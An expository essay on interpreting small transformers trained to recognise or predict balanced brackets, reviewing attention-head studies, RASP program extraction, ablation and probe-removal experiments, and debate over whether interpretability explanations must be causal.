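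Wang and Murfet interpret the higher scores as more networks implementing the nested rule. Some of the networks may instead have learned to reject strings that begin with `)`. A network that combined this check with the equal-count test would score about 0.55 on the left-out strings, which is close to the new average. Li and colleagues found no first-bracket networks with two or three layers, but they used the original training data, where the check is much less useful.

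Separately scoring the left-out strings that begin with ( would show how much of the rise comes from nesting. A network that checks only the totals and the first bracket would accept all of these strings, while one with a working horizon test would reject them.

The drop to 0.004 is easier to interpret, because a network with a score that low accepts nearly every left-out string, whatever its first bracket. The drop shows that which rule a network learns can depend heavily on training strings that both rules classify the same way.

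### A four-line program for nested brackets

The evidence so far concerns which strings networks accept. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted readable programs from trained transformers, including several that had learned nested brackets. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. One operation averages values over positions, as an attention head does, and another applies a function at each position, as an MLP does.

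Huang and colleagues' method starts by rewriting the whole network as a program that gives the same outputs. This works only if replacing each layer norm with a fixed linear map doesn't change the network's behaviour much. The first version of the program can be very long. For one network with four layers and four heads per layer, it had 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes as many lines as it can, substituting constants, and tries to replace the rest with simple standard operations. The extraction counts as a success if, on at least 90% of test strings, the program makes the same prediction as the network at every position.

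The networks had a different task from Redwood's. They read only valid strings and, after each symbol, predicted which symbols could come next, as the networks of Bhattamishra and colleagues did in 2020. The strings used one kind of bracket, and separate networks were trained on strings with maximum nesting depths of 2, 3, 4 and 12.

Huang and colleagues chose next-symbol prediction because networks trained to classify strings had learned shortcuts in their preliminary experiments. Random unbalanced strings were too easy to reject. Generating harder ones helped, but classifiers still learned shortcuts for depth-limited brackets. The extracted programs are therefore evidence about networks that predict the next symbol, and a classifier might work differently.

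The shortest bracket program, for a maximum depth of 4, has four lines and comes from a network with one layer:

1. At each position, take an even average over the start marker and all the brackets so far. This gives the fraction of symbols that are (, the fraction that are ), and the fraction that are the start marker.
2. Apply a function to these three fractions to get a score for each possible next symbol.
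3. Use the scores directly as logits.
4. Turn each logit into a separate yes-or-no prediction.

The function in the second line determines which symbols can come next. It allows another ( if the depth so far is less than 4, a ) if there have been more ( than ), and the end of the string if the totals are equal. Huang and colleagues worked out these conditions by feeding sample fractions into the function and looking at the results. The conditions therefore describe how the function behaves, and the program still contains a learned function at that line.

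After `(()`, for example, there are four symbols, counting the start marker: 2/4 are `(`, 1/4 are `)`, and 1/4 are the start marker. The surplus of `(` over `)` is 1/4, the same as the start marker's share, so the depth is 1. The program allows either bracket next but not the end of the string. After `((((`, the surplus is 4/5 and the start marker's share is 1/5, so the depth is 4 and the program doesn't allow another `(`.

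The start marker lets the network recover the depth, which the depth-to-length ratio alone doesn't determine. The marker occurs once, so its share of the average is one divided by the number of symbols. Dividing the depth-to-length ratio by that share gives the depth.

Two of the program's three conditions correspond to the tests in the 2022 network. The program allows the string to end only when the totals are equal, which is the equal-count test. It allows a ) only when the string has an unclosed (, which is the horizon test applied from the left, one bracket at a time. The remaining condition enforces the depth limit, which Redwood's task doesn't have.

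The calculation behind the conditions averages first and then applies a threshold, as in Redwood's account. It spreads attention evenly over the string so far, which avoids the stray attention weight on the wrong side that complicated Redwood's explanation.

The program has nothing like head 2.1, which searches all the positions for a nesting error. It doesn't need one, because the network makes a separate prediction at every position. Anyone who wants to check a whole string has to compare each bracket with the predictions that came before it. A classifier has to combine the information from all the positions itself, because it gives a single answer for the whole string. This may be why one layer was enough here, while none of the 90 one-layer classifiers learned the nested rule. The training was also more informative, because the labels showed at every position whether a closing bracket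 was allowed.

The programs for depths 2 and 12 are longer, with 9 and 14 lines. Both compute something similar, but their attention gives different weights to opening and closing brackets, so later steps correct for the imbalance. In the program for depth 12, one part also corrects mistakes made by another. The network for depth 12 has four layers, but all the attention and MLP steps in its program come from the first layer.

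For a depth of 3, the method extracted no program, because no fixed linear map could replace the layer norms. The network worked perfectly on strings three times as long as any in its training data, so the failure doesn't mean it had learned the task badly. The network may use the same kind of counting in a form the method can't handle.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), which also studied depth-limited brackets, found similar variety. Standard training produced very different solutions to the task even when the architecture was severely constrained. Finding the open proportion in one network, or in several, therefore doesn't guarantee that the next one will compute it with the same attention pattern.

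## Do heads that track nesting violations enforce the nesting rule?

Head 2.1 of the 2022 network concentrates its attention on positions that fail the horizon test. Attention weights only show which positions a head reads from, so this pattern doesn't establish that the head carries out the test. A better check needs many networks that learned different rules, like the 270 in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. Li and colleagues could tell how closely each network followed the nested rule from its answers on the left-out strings, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but wrong nesting. They could therefore check whether networks with heads that track nesting errors tend to follow the rule, and whether following it depends on those heads.

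### Two ways to track violations

These networks read from left to right, so a position violates the nesting rule if the closing brackets up to and including it outnumber the opening ones. Li and colleagues measured how much attention each head gives to each bracket from the end marker, where the network outputs its answer. A head tracks violations on a string if every violating position gets at least some cutoff amount of attention and every other position gets less, or the other way round. The cutoff can differ between strings. A head counts as violation-tracking if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

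Nearly all such heads belong to one of two types, each with the same 80% criterion:

- A violation-detecting head gives more attention to the violating positions.
- A sign-matching head gives more attention to the violating positions if the last bracket is at one, and to the other positions if it isn't.

The balance at the last bracket is the difference between the total numbers of opening and closing brackets. A sign-matching head therefore attends to violations only when the whole string has more closing brackets than opening ones.

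| String | Balance after each bracket, from the left | Violation-detecting head attends to | Sign-matching head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| `)(((` | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | all except 3 |

The first two strings have unequal totals, so they could occur in training. The third is a left-out string. Every left-out string ends with a balance of zero, so a sign-matching head that follows the same pattern on these strings will attend to everything except the errors.

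Among the networks with heads that track violations on ordinary strings, 81% have only sign-matching heads, 9% have only violation-detecting heads, 8% have both and 2% have neither. Violation-detecting heads, whose pattern most resembles that of head 2.1, are the rarer type.

The criterion may miss some useful heads because it sets a strict requirement for how attention is spread. A head that put all its attention on the first violation would be an excellent error detector, but it would fail the criterion on any string with a second violation.

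### Predicting the rule from ordinary strings

Li and colleagues classified the heads using only ordinary strings, then tested the networks on the left-out ones. Of the two- and three-layer networks with at least one violation-tracking head, 96% rejected more than half of the left-out strings. Of all the networks that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head.

None of the one-layer networks learned the nested rule, and none have violation-tracking heads. In deeper networks, these heads never occur in the first layer. This makes sense because the input vectors to first-layer heads don't yet contain any information about the balance.

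The figure of 96% depends partly on how many networks lean towards nesting. Li and colleagues therefore also calculated the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen network that leans towards nesting above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5. They tested the predictors on networks left out of the fitting. They first chose these networks at random, then left out every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay.

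| Predictor | Networks left out at random | Whole settings left out |
|---|---|---|
| Violation-tracking head on ordinary strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings predict the rule best when the predictor has been fitted to networks with the same settings. For networks with other settings, they are nearly useless, but the heads still have some predictive value.

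However, the five attention statistics predict slightly better than the heads, even though they are unrelated to nesting. They include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. The heads' predictive success is therefore weak evidence that tracking violations in particular matters. One advantage of the heads is that a person could guess in advance which rule they indicate, whereas the statistics can be used to predict only after someone fits them to networks with known scores.

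### Making all the attention uniform

To test whether the networks rely on these patterns, Li and colleagues replaced the attention in every head with uniform attention, so that each position attended equally to all the positions available to it. They left the other components in place.

Networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the left-out strings, as we would expect if those heads help enforce the nested rule. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, which suggests that those heads interfere with the rule, even though both types are associated with it about equally strongly.

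The networks probably did not improve simply by becoming more likely to call any string unbalanced. Half of the ordinary strings are balanced, and accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.5% on average, so the networks still accepted nearly all of the balanced ones.

The definition of a sign-matching head may explain the interference. On a left-out string, the head steers the end marker's attention away from the violations, and uniform attention gives them back an equal share. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest that the heads are either a side effect of learning the nested rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. Weight decay makes sign-matching heads more common, so they are probably not leftovers like the first-bracket circuit.

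Two details limit what the ablation can show about individual heads. First, it flattens every head in the network, including any important ones that occur alongside the violation-tracking heads. Second, when Li and colleagues flattened one head at a time, they found the same opposite effects, but weaker.

Second, the opposite effects appear only when the heads are classified by their behaviour on the left-out strings. When heads were classified on ordinary strings, ablating either type tended to lower the rejection rate. This may be partly because heads change type. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings became violation-detecting on the left-out ones. Someone with only ordinary strings could use the heads to predict the nested rule, but could not tell which heads would interfere with it.

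The interference may also be specific to brackets. Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. For "The dog that can bark will run", the correct rule moves "will" to the front, while a simpler rule moves "can", the first auxiliary verb. Models with an attention head that picks out the main clause's auxiliary were more likely to follow the correct rule on unfamiliar sentences. Ablating those heads changed the average result by less than one percentage point in either direction.

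### What a test on ordinary strings can miss

Across networks, the effect of ablation on ordinary strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on left-out strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup circuits that compensate for the lost attention when strings are familiar but become unreliable when they are unfamiliar.

Part of this may have a simpler explanation. Comparing the totals is enough to classify every ordinary string, and the comparison needs only an average over the whole string, which uniform attention from the end marker provides. The ablation can therefore destroy a network's check on nesting while leaving this comparison intact, so a small drop on ordinary strings is not evidence that the attention patterns were unimportant.

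Redwood's random strings include some with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but wrong nesting, so its tests could detect nesting failures, though not very sensitively. If all the strings had 40 brackets, about 4% of Redwood's data would be unbalanced strings that only the horizon test can reject, so disabling that test completely would lower accuracy by about four percentage points. A separate score for those strings would show the damage much more clearly than the average over all strings.

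A similar problem affects simplified copies of a network, which researchers make by compressing or grouping its internal representations. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* reports that such copies generally match the original less well on data unlike the training data. For instance, a copy may fail on brackets nested more deeply than those in training, even when the original handles them.

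### Uniform attention can be enough

There is also a theoretical reason to be cautious when interpreting attention patterns. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate correctly nested strings of any length, with several kinds of bracket and a limit on depth. It needs a causal mask and a start marker but no position vectors. Networks they trained with attention fixed to be uniform reached over 99% accuracy.

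The proof concerns networks whose first layer outputs a vector that depends only on each bracket's kind and depth. Take the beginning of a string and insert more and more copies of a matched pair of brackets. The pairs are already closed, so they should not affect which bracket can come next. If a pair's two contributions to the second layer's attention output did not cancel, their total would grow with every copy. Layer norm rescales the sum to a fixed length, so the extra pairs would eventually drown out the brackets that are still open. To predict perfectly at every length, the network therefore needs each pair to cancel:

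e^(s_open) · v_open + e^(s_close) · v_close = 0,

where s is the attention score of a bracket and v is the vector that the head takes from it, after layer norm has subtracted its mean. With uniform attention the scores are equal, so the condition is simply that v_open and v_close are opposite. Head 0.0 of the 2022 network also writes nearly opposite vectors for the two brackets.

The theorem is about generating strings, but a classifier can also check nesting with uniform attention when there is only one kind of bracket. The first layer averages the brackets up to each position, and its MLP writes 1 where closing brackets outnumber opening ones and 0 elsewhere. The second layer averages these numbers at the end marker. For a string of 40 brackets with two markers, this average is 1/42 if there is one violation and exactly zero if there are none, so the last MLP can distinguish the two cases.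 Concentrating attention on the violation strengthens the signal, which helps in practice, but the nested rule doesn't require it. This fits the finding that about a third of the networks leaning towards the nested rule have no violation-tracking head.

Ordinary training doesn't reliably lead to one attention pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks from 40 random starting points, and all of them were at least 97% accurate. The average squared difference between two networks' second-layer attention on the same string was about 2.2, not far below the 2.85 for completely random patterns.

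### Information that a network contains but may not use

The same question arises for information in the residual stream. Sharma and colleagues removed the depth signal that a probe could read from their networks, and accuracy barely changed, although the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Removing the eight directions that best encoded the distance between brackets in the nesting structure lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, whereas removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5 points.

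However, these networks needed depth less than Redwood's did, because depth alone doesn't determine the right kind of closing bracket. Where Sharma and colleagues removed the signal may matter too. They fitted the probes to the output of the final layer, and removing directions there comes too late to affect the attention used to find the matching opening bracket. When they instead removed the corresponding directions from the vectors that determine the attention scores, attention to the matching bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points, from about 98% or more. So the networks do seem to use depth and distance information, but at an earlier step.

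Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, reports an apparently opposite result. Singh trained one-layer transformers on strings in which each kind of bracket must balance on its own. Removing the main direction that a probe used to read the depth lowered the share of strings predicted without a mistake to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. In this task, the depths determine which brackets can come next. But Singh removed the direction just before the final linear map, so the experiment shows that the map uses the depth signal but doesn't show how the network computes it.

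Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found a problem that affects both kinds of result. Suppose a network stores the same number twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the number perfectly from the second. Accuracy collapses if the later layers use the first copy and stays the same if they use the second. The network still has the number in both cases, so the effect on accuracy doesn't show whether the network needs it.

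Jiang trained a four-layer transformer to output the nesting depth. Deleting the direction that a probe used to read depth reduced the network's accuracy above chance by close to a third, but a new probe still read the depth perfectly. Deleting 32 directions, found by fitting one probe after another, reduced it by 83%, compared with 4% for 32 random directions. Even after 100 of the 128 directions were deleted, a new probe did better than chance. The small effect of removing depth in Sharma and colleagues' networks is therefore weak evidence that those networks didn't use depth.

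Their attention result avoids this weakness because blocking the route to the matching opening bracket removes a path through the network, whatever form the information takes. The drop of about 97 points is hard to explain unless the networks needed that path. Other networks may use a different path, though. One they trained from another random start was about as accurate but did the specialised lookup in its first layer.

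### Must an explanation be causal?

Many researchers want an explanation to identify what produces a network's behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls this standard ontological faithfulness and distinguishes it from instrumental adequacy, where a probe only has to predict a label. In one of its examples, a probe identified parts of speech from the activations of the language model BERT with over 97% accuracy, but removing the information the probe used had little effect on how well BERT predicted words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related argument that a causal explanation implies claims about what would happen if someone altered the network's internal state, so checking the explanation requires altering that state.

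Li and colleagues think prediction can be enough. An earlier workshop version of the study, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), had already questioned whether intervention is the only basis for explaining behaviour. Li and colleagues compare their approach to twin studies in genetics, which are correlational but highly valued, whereas editing a single gene can disrupt unrelated processes. They call their aim instrumentalist, after the view in philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations. On this view, violation-tracking heads are worth knowing about because they help researchers predict what a network will do, even if the network would do it without them.

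Some researchers define faithfulness in terms of prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which is about language models' explanations of their own answers, calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

Looking for causal mechanisms can be useful even when the goal is only to predict a model's behavior. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that the features with a distinctive causal role were the most robust predictors of whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs.

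This standard is also hard to meet. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

I think Li and colleagues' correlations are useful for guessing which rule a new network will follow, provided there are many similar networks to learn from. But whether a head enforces the rule is a causal question, and the correlations gave the wrong answer for the sign-matching heads.

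A single network, such as the one from 2022, can't show a correlation across networks. The evidence that head 2.1 helps with the horizon test comes from swapping its output between strings, which is much better evidence than its attention pattern alone. A more direct test of the pattern would be to make the head's attention uniform and count how many strings like `())(()` the network then accepts.
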